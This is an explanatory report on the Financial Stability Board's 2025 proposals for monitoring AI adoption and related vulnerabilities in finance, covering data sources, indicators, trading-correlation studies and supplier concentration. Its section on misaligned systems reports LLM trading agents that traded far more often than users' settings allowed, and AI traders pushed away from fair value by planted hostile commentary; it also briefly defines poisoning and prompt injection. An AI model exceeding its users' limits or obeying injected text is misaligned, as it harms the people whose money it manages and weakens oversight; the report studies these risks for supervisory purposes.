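# The Financial Stability Board's 2025 proposals for monitoring AI in finance

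## What the FSB examined and how authorities collect data on AI in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates the work of the national central banks, supervisors and market regulators that oversee banks, insurers, asset managers and securities firms. In October 2025 it released *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, a report on how these authorities can track the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance and the weaknesses that may come with it. The report describes what data authorities already collect, proposes indicators, and examines one case, the dependence of financial institutions on a few suppliers of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or code).

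The FSB's members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and the global groupings of regulators (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, so a proposal takes effect only where a national authority adopts it under its own powers. The FSB cannot require banks to report on AI, so it depends on the data its members already collect or can be persuaded to start collecting.

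A financial stability vulnerability is a weakness in the financial system that can turn a shock into wider harm. The classic example is a bank that funds long-term loans with deposits its customers can withdraw overnight. This weakness is always present but does damage only when many customers withdraw their money at once. Authorities can rarely forecast shocks, so they monitor vulnerabilities.

The FSB first examined AI in a 2017 report, which catalogued uses such as credit scoring, trading, portfolio management and compliance. It returned to the subject two years after the launch of ChatGPT with *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which named four main vulnerabilities that AI could amplify. The first is third-party dependence and provider concentration. Institutions rely on a few outside firms for chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models, so one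 failure could disrupt many institutions at once. The second is market correlations, because institutions that use the same models and data may trade, lend and set prices alike, and so deepen a market fall. The third is cyber risk, because attackers can use AI and each new AI service that an institution connects to gives them another way in. The fourth covers model risk, data quality and governance. Some models are so hard to explain, and their training data so opaque, that an institution with weak controls may not notice when the output is wrong.

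The FSB was also concerned that generative AI could increase financial fraud and help people spread disinformation in markets, and that misaligned systems, which do not stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits, could behave in ways that harm stability. The FSB could not tell how far any of this had gone, and wrote in 2024 that the lack of comprehensive data on adoption complicated its assessment. South Africa, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2025, then asked it to report on how authorities could monitor adoption and assess the vulnerabilities. The Financial Stability Board (2025) delivered the report to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors for their meeting of 15–16 October.

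### The evidence behind the 2025 report

In early 2025 the FSB sent its members a questionnaire about how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents have supervisory duties, such as checking the soundness of banks or policing conduct in markets. The FSB then interviewed authorities with experience in the area, reviewed public surveys and data, and met financial institutions, academics and AI providers.

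The questionnaire covered the authorities' own practice, so it produced no new figures on how many banks use AI. The sample was also small, some jurisdictions answered more than once, and the FSB reported its results on vulnerabilities in words ("many", "several", "a few") without counts. The results are good enough to tell a common method from a rare one, but not to make much finer comparisons.

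A large majority of respondents collect some data on AI adoption, but their definitions differ and they seldom collect it on a regular schedule. The most common method is surveying institutions, followed by research with public data. Many also use supervisory reporting, and some buy data from private vendors or receive indicators from other public bodies. Just over half of the supervisors that collect such data publish aggregate findings, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

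Vulnerabilities proved harder to monitor than adoption. Many respondents rely on exercises built for other purposes, such as operational incident reports or outsourcing reviews, and struggle to isolate the AI-related part. If an AI supplier's outage is reported only as an IT failure, the supervisor learns little about AI from it. Few respondents collect any data on market correlations.

### Asking the institutions

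Surveys of institutions give authorities details that public data lack about how firms use AI and what risks they perceive. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator, jointly survey many kinds of firm, and their surveys are among the richest public sources on AI suppliers. Japan's Financial Services Agency also surveys many kinds of firm. In the first half of 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental research organisation, ran a survey in Italy under four national authorities, aimed at every supervised participant in the financial markets. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, limited its survey to capital markets.

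These surveys take staff time at both the authorities and the firms. A small majority are voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that do not, which could bias estimates of AI adoption in either direction. One authority told the FSB that it got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey because the questions were simple and firms with little to report could finish quickly. That suggests that such firms drop out of longer surveys, leaving keen adopters overrepresented. But a trading firm whose advantage comes from its models has a reason not to respond, which would lower the estimate. An authority that knows which firms did not respond can at least check whether they are large.

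Compulsory supervisory reporting avoids part of this problem. Over a third of the respondents with supervisory powers have some AI-related reporting in place, and several others instead hold regular conversations or workshops on selected use cases. Reporting can give supervisors detailed information about each supervised firm, and they can follow up on unusual answers. It takes more resources to set up than a one-off survey, so the FSB suggests adding questions to existing returns where possible. AI companies that sell models to banks are usually not supervised firms, so supervisors know about them only through their customers' answers.

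Authorities also gather information through industry outreach, which includes roundtables, working groups, innovation hubs, regulatory sandboxes and formal requests for comment. In 2021 five US federal agencies asked the public about financial institutions' use of AI and received around 100 letters from institutions, technology firms, trade associations, consultants and others. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority launched a public-private forum in 2020 that discussed data, model risk and governance in quarterly meetings and workshops. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) held confidential one-to-one sessions with market participants, academics and AI vendors for its October 2024 report on global financial stability.

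Authorities can learn from conversations of this kind why firms adopt a tool or hold back, which they cannot learn from a tick-box form. But institutions are guarded in public settings, and the meetings take a lot of time and are hard to repeat in the same form. The 100 letters of 2021 predate ChatGPT, and authorities cannot update them without running the exercise again. The FSB values outreach mainly as a complement to other sources, which seems right because outreach is more useful for deciding what to measure than for measuring it.

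### Direct and proxy indicators

The methods described so far require the institutions' cooperation. Public and vendor data do not, and they tend to arrive more often, but much of the evidence they provide is indirect. The FSB distinguishes direct indicators, which measure something itself, from proxy indicators, which are used when direct data are missing. For example, the share of banks that use AI for lending is a direct indicator of adoption, while the number of AI patents that banks file is a proxy. The same indicator can be direct for one question and a proxy for another. A count of institutions that use AI measures adoption directly but is a rather weak proxy for how likely their trades are to move together.

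### The US Census series

The FSB's leading example of a public source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business receives it every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that about 20,000 businesses responded per round in late 2025. The survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. The FSB found from the answers that securities and investment firms used AI more often than lenders and insurers did, and that lenders' use rose sharply in 2025. No supervisor in the member survey collects data as often as once a quarter.

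The FSB warned that the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly and that many small firms in an average can hide what large ones do. Across the whole economy, according to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 2.2% of the survey's responses but employ 56% of workers. In a count of firms, a two-person insurance agency counts as much as a global bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put AI use at 18% of all firms around the end of 2025, and at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. For monitoring financial stability, it would be better to weight firms by assets or by their role in payments and lending, and employment is a poor substitute for either.

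On 17 November 2025, less than six weeks after the FSB published its report, the Bureau broadened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. The rate for all firms was about 10% at the end of the old series and about 18% at the start of the new one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). In finance, Allen found growth of 127%, or 9.3 percentage points, over the last year of the old series, which implies a rate of roughly 17% in September 2025. By the end of December, under the new wording, the rate was about 30%. Some of that gap is real growth over three months, but most of it must come from the wording, because the sector had taken a full year to add the previous nine points.

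The old wording also gave a misleading picture of large firms. In September 2025, a chart from the investment company Apollo Global Management appeared to show their use of AI declining. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reran the numbers a year later. About 12% of firms with 250 or more employees had said yes under the old question, compared with about 30% under the new one by February 2026 and about 40% by October. When the Apollo chart appeared, many large firms were probably using AI for work that the old question left out.

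A second change followed within the year. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and from 19 October the Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", with a new list of examples. The national rate hardly moved. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two. But more respondents seem unsure how to answer. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% did not know whether they used the technology, compared with the 10 to 11% that Allen found in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

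The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the series' May 2026 figure for finance. Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an education news site, had reported a later one by early September. The table shows both alongside two other measures of the same sector.

| What the figure counts in US finance | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | about 17% | calculated from Allen |
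| Firms using AI in any business function | end of 2025 | about 30% | Allen |
| Firms using AI in any business function | early May 2026 | 33.9% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Firms using AI in any business function | summer 2026 | 36.0% | Poets&Quants for Undergrads |
| Very large firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50–60% (range also covers information and professional services) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
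| Workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 63% | Allen |

Small changes in these figures mean little. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in finance between December and May, even though the rate rose from 30% to 33.9%. Health care, the sector that Kent Applied follows, dropped by three percentage points between two rounds in early 2026, although the survey's wording had not changed. The gap between finance and the rest of the economy is much more robust, as the national rate in May was 19.8%.

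Vendor data from the payments company Ramp show that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact figure as 55.9%, more than double the Census rate, and explains that Ramp counts any business in its sample that made a positive payment for AI in a month. A payment is stronger evidence than a manager's recollection, but this measure gives full weight to a single cheap subscription and leaves out free tools, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of the economy. Benaich compares both figures with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. An authority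 that buys such data for the financial sector needs to know who is in the sample before it interprets the rate.

### Patents, fund documents, job postings and incident reports

Patent filings provide data on the institutions that the Census survey covers worst. The FSB counted over 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years from the US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important. AI's share of all their applications grew steadily for most of the decade, then levelled off over the last three years. Generative AI arrived during those three years, so the plateau more likely reflects a move from building models to renting them, which leaves banks nothing to patent, than a loss of interest. Patent offices also tend to publish applications about eighteen months after filing, so the most recent figures are provisional. Patents are better evidence of invention than of use,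 and the FSB called the share a measure of innovation. They can still help answer narrow questions, and the IMF has used patent applications to follow AI in algorithmic trading.

Text is even easier to collect. Researchers at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, counted AI-related terms in the regulatory and marketing documents of EU investment funds. This method covers a whole industry without a questionnaire, but funds write these documents partly to sell themselves. A fund may mention AI because it uses a model to pick shares, because it buys shares in AI companies, or because the word attracts investors, and a raw count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Only the first has much to do with how the fund will behave in a falling market. Counts of AI mentions in earnings calls and annual reports, which the FSB also lists, have the same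 problem.

Job postings, which firms such as Indeed and Lightcast compile, show which institutions are looking for AI skills and how that demand changes. The data are timely and can identify individual employers. But postings reflect hiring plans, and they give little information about what a new employee will build or whether the institution will rely on it.

For cyber risk, the FSB points to the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database that draws on news reports. It is the only source in this group that covers harm rather than adoption. It misses incidents that the press doesn't report, and a bank that has quietly contained an attack has good reason to avoid publicity. A rising count may therefore reflect more attacks, more press coverage, or both.

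The FSB advises authorities to use a range of such indicators together instead of relying on any one. This helps when the indicators have different errors, but patents and job postings largely share the same one, because they cover institutions that build AI and miss those that buy it ready-made. Both could level off while dependence on outside suppliers, the first vulnerability on the FSB's 2024 list, was growing.

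## Choosing indicators for adoption, markets, cyber risk, models and fraud

Public data cover only part of what authorities need, so the Financial Stability Board set out five criteria for data that authorities collect themselves. The data should relate to a vulnerability on the 2024 list, represent institutions of different sizes, activities and regulatory status, and use standard-setting bodies' definitions where possible. Authorities should collect the data regularly, because a snapshot of AI use soon goes out of date, and should keep the burden on institutions proportionate to the risk.

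These tests can conflict. Suppose a securities regulator wants to know which pre-trained models trading firms rely on. The answer helps with market correlations only if it names the model, the version and the purpose. It is representative only if it covers hedge funds and small dealers, some of which may not report to that regulator. Firms can switch models within weeks, so an annual return would soon be out of date, but a quarterly one would take four times the work. FSB members recommended cutting surveys to a few high-value questions, which would ease the burden, but the version and the purpose would probably be dropped first. And if the regulator updates its definition of AI to keep up with the technology, it can no longer compare results with earlier years, as happened to the Census Bureau in November 2025. The FSB leaves authorities to decide how to weigh these tests. Relevance should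 probably come first, because a figure that bears on no vulnerability is not worth collecting, even if it is cheap and timely.

The table lists the FSB's indicators by subject, apart from those for AI suppliers.

| Subject | Indicators | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of use cases; share of institutions using AI; patents, hiring and technology spending | Institutions; public and vendor data for the proxies |
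| Market correlations | Number of institutions using each pre-trained model or data source; statistical links between AI use and volatility; autonomy of models | Institutions; market data and academic research |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks, internal incidents and incidents at providers; use of AI in defence | Incident reports, supervisory reviews, surveys |
| Models and governance | AI share of model inventories; supervisory findings; degree of automated decision-making | Supervisors and the institutions they examine |
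| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud cases involving generative AI; disinformation campaigns; customer complaints | Institutions, complaint records, media monitoring |

### Adoption

An inventory of use cases labels each use of AI by financial activity (such as trading or lending), type of AI, and materiality, which is how much the use matters to the institution. The types include generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. Materiality ranges from low-risk internal processes to core business lines and critical operations. Without the materiality label, a bank with 200 tools for drafting emails would look more exposed than one with a single model that approves mortgages. Institutions would normally assign this label themselves, which is a weakness.

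The share of institutions that use AI is easier to collect and compare, but it becomes less useful to authorities as it rises. Once nearly every large bank uses AI for something, the share can hardly increase, even if banks come to rely on AI much more. The FSB therefore suggests breaking it down by use case, type of model and size of institution.

Listed institutions report their technology and research spending in public filings. Unlike patents and job postings, these figures also cover institutions that buy AI ready-made. But a bank's technology budget also pays for payment systems and old mainframes, and if AI gets cheaper, a bank can use more of it without spending more.

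An authority can check a proxy against a small amount of direct data. The academic paper *Generative AI and Asset Management* pairs an indirect measure of hedge funds' reliance on generative AI with a survey of fund managers, which supported the measure. A supervisor could question thirty institutions closely and see whether hiring or spending ranks them in the same order as their answers do.

### Market correlations

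The FSB offers only proxies for market correlations. A direct indicator would measure how AI models interact in a market or behave in a stress test, but the FSB found neither kind available in 2025. It also saw little evidence that AI-driven correlations had affected market outcomes.

The simplest proxy is the number of institutions that use each widely used pre-trained model, with details such as the model's objective, time horizon and data. A low count is reassuring only if firms that use different models behave differently.

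In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven large language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fundamental value, then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs. The more capable the two models in a pair, the more alike their remaining trades were. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect, though the study had few same-company pairs and could have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that counting how many firms use each model could miss similar trading by firms that use different models.

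If N traders each have leftover trades with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not change. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. On those numbers, an unlimited number of such models would diversify about as well as two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

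Acting alike is not always harmful. In a simulated market for one asset, Ross and colleagues found that prices tracked fundamental value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then they showed every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times the baseline. The simulation had no informed human traders to bet against the error, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to real markets. But the result suggests that shared data sources, which the FSB mentions alongside shared models, deserve at least as much attention as shared models.

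Authorities could repeat the 64-scenario exercise themselves whenever a major model comes out. This would place no burden on institutions and would measure similarity of behaviour more directly than counting customers. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that trading volume rises when language models disagree, which is some evidence that such a measure would relate to real trading.

### What ChatGPT outages reveal

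The FSB's second proxy is a statistical link between AI use and the volatility or co-movement of prices. The FSB warns that causality is hard to establish and suggests working with academics. Its example is a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, which uses ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. Investors lose access to ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the market, so any change in trading during an outage is probably due to that loss.

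The researchers found eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, Chong reports that the outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours and that trading volume fell by roughly 10% relative to its average. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article from the same university, Lee puts the fall at roughly 6%. Neither article explains the difference. Volume did not start to fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

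In the published version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) report a larger drop for companies with fresh news and for companies with more short-term institutional investors. Return variance and the short-run effect of trades on prices also fell, which they interpret as signs of less informed trading. They also find that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, but it does not show that they acted alike. Volume would fall during an outage whether ChatGPT had been leading all its users to buy the same share or leading half of them to buy and half to sell. Lower variance is as consistent with less herding as with a drop in informed trading. The outages also date from 2023, when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT. Cheng told Lee that if nearly everyone relied on one tool there would "only be one voice in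 the market", but added that large institutions usually have several.

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) looked for herding directly by comparing 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. The study also identifies trades by retail investors, whose volume fell by 5.6% during outages. Share prices also moved together less, with the strongest common factor explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and company-specific volatility by 12.1%.

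That is the pattern one would expect if ChatGPT synchronised its users, but the evidence is weaker than the 1.6 million observations suggest. Market-wide volatility is the same for all shares, so that test relies on only 21 events. A slight drop in retail trades may not explain a 27.5% fall, and institutions lost ChatGPT at the same time. The size of the imbalance between retail buying and selling, perhaps the clearest sign of herding, did not change significantly. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study with better evidence on direction. In it, retail trades began to follow AI-generated sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages.

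Outage studies also miss software that was written with AI's help but no longer needs it. An analysis of cryptocurrency trading published with *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers, found that outages delayed new trading code while bots already in operation kept running. The AI companies' own records would give a fuller picture. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed queries from one provider and found that the overall sentiment of its answers correlated with abnormal share returns on the same day. Financial authorities, however, usually have no power to demand such records.

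### Autonomous trading

The FSB also wants information on how autonomous AI models are in trading, lending and asset allocation, because without human oversight there may be nobody to interrupt herding. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of such trading. In early 2026, 3,505 AI agents, all running the same model, traded 12 novelty cryptocurrencies for 21 days with their users' real money. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour.

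Other figures in the record are less alarming than they look. The researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That averages more than one every ten minutes of the experiment, so the threshold picks up routine trading. The agents' portfolios grew more alike, but the organisers kept removing the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from. The experiment also had no comparison group of people or of agents running on other models.

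In the same team's later system, agents saw a list of the three assets with the largest gains. They chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was not on the list. An authority that recorded only the model and its level of autonomy would miss this cause of correlated trading, because it would have no record of the list the agents were shown.

Simulation may eventually supply the direct indicator that the FSB lacked. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank of England was working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents herd, but the letter gave no results.

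### Cyber incidents

Authorities have more events to count for cyber risk, which the FSB's chair ranked as the most immediate concern in August 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The FSB proposes separate counts for attacks on the financial sector, incidents inside institutions and incidents at suppliers such as cloud platforms and model developers. The attacks include poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data or weights, and prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that makes it reveal confidential information. Inside an institution, an employee may paste sensitive data into an outside AI tool, or someone may misconfigure a model. The FSB also suggests registers of AI tools for cyber defence, which institutions could use to learn from one another.

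To make reports comparable, the FSB points to its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard form for cyber and other operational incidents that it completed in April 2025. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that countries had developed their reporting rules separately, so an international bank could face several different forms after one incident. FIRE has 87 items, 48 of which are essential by the final report. An institution files a first notice with the basic facts and adds to it as it learns more. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025) says national regulators may adopt all, some or none of FIRE.

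A common form helps authorities compare what institutions report, but institutions can report only what they detect. A bank that starts logging what its staff type into chatbots will find leaks that it used to miss, so its count will rise as its controls improve. A bank can tell that someone attacked its own AI system, but it can seldom tell whether a criminal used AI to write a phishing email or find a software flaw. Counts will therefore cover attacks on AI systems much better than attacks that use AI, which are probably more common. Authorities also need a rule for counting shared events, because two hundred institutions could each report the same failure at a model company.

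The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database that the FSB lists as a source, covers hazards as well as incidents. Its entries include *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), whose summary includes the words "No harm has occurred yet", and *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Unless users filter out such entries, the count will rise when a central bank talks more about AI risk. Hours of lost service or the number of customers affected would be more reliable measures than the number of incidents, because a small incident that a bank has only just learned to detect would barely change them.

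### Models and governance

Supervisors in many countries already examine how individual banks manage their models. The FSB proposes adding up the results across institutions. One candidate indicator is AI's share of the models in each institution's inventory, ideally with high-risk uses counted separately. This share can rise even if a bank adds no AI, because retiring old statistical models also raises it. It can also miss a general-purpose chatbot that staff use for analysis but nobody has registered as a model.

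Supervisory findings are more informative because an examiner has looked at the system. The FSB would sort them by the source of the problem, such as explainability, validation or data governance. But a supervisor that launches a review of AI will find more problems that year even if firms' practices haven't worsened, so authorities should publish the number of findings per examination.

The degree of automated decision-making matters because a model's mistake does more damage when nobody checks it. This is a particular worry with language models, whose answers are harder to assess than a numerical forecast. An employee who approves several hundred AI recommendations a day and almost never rejects one provides only nominal oversight. A supervisor would learn more from the share of recommendations that staff reject, and how often those rejections turn out to be right, than from whether a human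 formally approves each one.

### Fraud and disinformation

For fraud, the FSB suggests counting cases that involve generative AI, such as deepfakes, synthetic identities and false claims, and assessing how well institutions are prepared. It regards customer complaints as a possible first signal. Complaints can reveal a new type of fraud before an institution has a category for it, but a customer who sent money after a phone call may never learn that the voice was cloned. Attributing cases to AI is at least as hard for fraud as for cyberattacks. Total fraud losses by payment method would show whether fraud was growing, though not how much of it involved AI.

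Authorities need faster data on disinformation because a false story about a bank could set off withdrawals within hours, long before complaints reach them. The FSB proposes tracking false news and manipulated media that sway investors, and assessing their effect on markets. The experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests monitoring the effect on AI traders too, since false commentary led them away from the correct price without any human reading it.

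### Misaligned systems

The FSB discusses misaligned AI systems in a separate box. It defines misalignment as a divergence between a system's objectives, outputs or decisions and the standards that its developers or users intended. It says that methods for finding such systems are immature and that specific indicators are hard to identify. It suggests instead reviewing institutions' model inventories and risk management, in particular "the share of critical AI systems that are not calibrated" to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical boundaries.

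An institution can count its critical systems, but it could not know what share of them are misaligned, because it can count only the misaligned ones it has found. A bank that finds a critical system breaking the law has to fix it or switch it off, so a careful bank would report a figure close to zero, as would a bank that had never looked. Two banks could also honestly give different answers about the same lending model because they apply different ethical standards.

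Testing does not fully solve the problem, because a system can behave well in every situation the tester thought of and still fail in others. When Ross and colleagues gave their AI traders ordinary market commentary, every order moved the price towards fair value. With the hostile commentary, only 68%, 54% and 42% of the three models' orders did so. A bank that had tested them only on ordinary commentary would have missed this. Written limits do not guarantee compliance either. In the later trading system that Barton and colleagues studied, agents often traded far more frequently than their users' settings allowed, because the users' written strategies called for it.

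An institution could report how many of its critical systems it tested in the past year against a stated list of legal and internal limits, whether the tests included hostile inputs, how many systems failed, and how long the repairs took. These figures would measure the institution's effort to find misalignment rather than how much exists, but a supervisor could verify them.

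## Measuring dependence on a few AI suppliers

The FSB chose dependence on suppliers of generative AI for its case study. Authorities have made more progress on this vulnerability than on the others, often because they already collected data on outsourcing. Institutions also find this dependence hard to avoid, because developing a leading model takes so much money and expertise that they must often either use another company's model or not use generative AI at all.

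### The supply chain

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. For example, a bank's staff might use an assistant that summarises loan files. The assistant is the application, and it sends each file to a model that a company such as OpenAI has trained on a large collection of text. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on specialised chips from a firm such as Nvidia. The bank may have a contract only with the firm that sold it the assistant. The model, cloud and chip companies are then its nth-party providers (suppliers further up the chain), and the bank may not know who they are.

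In mid-2025 chips were the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain, though there were modest signs of new competition. A few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, also dominated cloud computing, where data centres are expensive to build and customers face high costs if they switch providers. Companies with many users collect more training data, which they use to improve their services and attract still more users. High development costs also push the market for models towards concentration. Concentration in applications varies by type of software. A few platforms may control one type, such as tools for managing customer relationships, while many firms compete in another.

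Vertical integration, where one company owns several layers, deepens the dependence. Google, for example, sells both cloud computing and models. The FSB found that such companies bundle their services and may set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using rivals' technology. A model tuned for its owner's cloud can be faster and cheaper, so a bank has good reason to accept the bundle, but switching suppliers will then be harder. AI agents could add to the problem because they connect to many of an institution's other tools.

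Open-weight models can reduce dependence on a few AI developers. Their developers publish the learned parameters, so a bank can run the model on its own servers and keep using it even if the developer goes out of business. The FSB cited R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and counted six openly licensed models among the top 25 on the public leaderboard LMArena on 1 July 2025. Proprietary models still performed better overall and had more users. Using an open-weight model also doesn't reduce dependence on chip suppliers, and a bank that rents servers to run it still depends on a cloud company. Small models do more to reduce these dependencies because they need much less computing power.

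Evidence from 2026 suggests that some financial institutions use open-weight models, but that these models have not displaced the big suppliers. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's open-weight models. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the industry. The four model shares total 183%, so the average respondent used nearly two of these companies, and at least 33% must have used both OpenAI and Google. Respondents therefore depend less on a single model company than the 76% alone might suggest. But a bank that uses OpenAI for customer service and Google for coding can't necessarily swap one for the other. The DeepSeek figure also doesn't distinguish institutions that run the model themselves from those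 that use it through another company's cloud.

### The FSB's five steps

In 2023 the FSB published a toolkit for managing all kinds of third-party risk, and its 2025 report applies the toolkit to AI. An authority first maps financial institutions' relationships with suppliers. It then works out which services are critical, how far institutions rely on the same providers, and how easily they could replace them. Finally, it judges whether a failure would harm the wider financial system. The danger is greatest when a service is both critical and widely used. A vital service used by only one small insurer poses little threat to the system, as does a popular one that institutions could do without.

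| Step | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Map relationships | Share of AI applications that come from third parties, use pre-trained models or run off the premises; registers of AI suppliers; notices of incidents at suppliers; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI |
| Assess criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical third-party applications; AI services in recovery and resolution plans or in banks' maps of their critical operations |
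| Measure concentration | Number of services, and of critical services, that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers; market shares in each layer; exposure to particular countries or regions |
| Assess substitutability | Relative cost and performance of services; cost and time of switching; number of competing providers; number of firms using vertically integrated systems |
| Judge systemic relevance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI; share of sector assets held by all institutions in that position |

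Most authorities had covered only the first few rows of this table by 2025. Many of the supervisors in the member survey tracked third-party relationships, several looked at which providers institutions used most often, and a few tried to assess criticality. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining substitutability in depth.

### Mapping relationships

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results of its third joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which 118 firms answered, 50 of them UK banks. Third parties had implemented 33% of the firms' AI use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The share was highest in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%).

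On 26 October 2026, the regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It drew 196 responses, 105 of them to the full questionnaire, and the third-party share had risen to 39%, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

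A use case counts as a third-party implementation if an outside firm does most of the development or deployment. The FSB heard that firms interpret this differently when they buy a model and then modify it, with some calling the result third-party and others calling it internal. The 2026 figures suggest that the effect is large. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems, while third-party implementations made up only 39%. So even if every third-party system were generative, at least 17% of all systems would be generative AI that firms regarded as their own work. Hardly any of those firms can have trained the underlying model themselves. The third-party share therefore understates dependence on model companies, which is a good reason to ask about pre-trained models separately, as the FSB suggests.

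Results from Switzerland and Japan are less detailed but also show that many firms depend on outside suppliers for AI. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, found in 2022 and 2024 that most firms using AI bought at least some of it from outside suppliers, and that many smaller institutions relied on them entirely. In the 2024 survey, over 90% of respondents that used AI used chatbots from AI companies. Japan's Financial Services Agency found in 2024 that many firms used vendors' AI products, and that some chose open-source options to avoid relying on one provider.

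Supplier registers have gaps too. A register built on outsourcing agreements may omit open-weight models and free software libraries, because a bank can download them without signing a contract. The bank also has little recourse if that software contains a serious bug. Registers may also miss AI built into ordinary business software. The British firms surveyed in 2024 expected such "hidden" models to be among the three risks that would grow most over the next three years.

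### Why criticality is hard to assess

The FSB calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The same product can be critical at one bank but not at another. For example, if two banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud and only one has kept its old system on standby, an outage will be much more serious for the bank without a backup.

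Criticality also changes over time, sometimes without any event that a supervisor would notice. A bank may first pilot a tool as a convenience for staff who can still do the work by hand. Two years later those staff have left and the bank cannot work without the tool, although its contract with the supplier has not changed. The FSB therefore recommends periodic reassessment.

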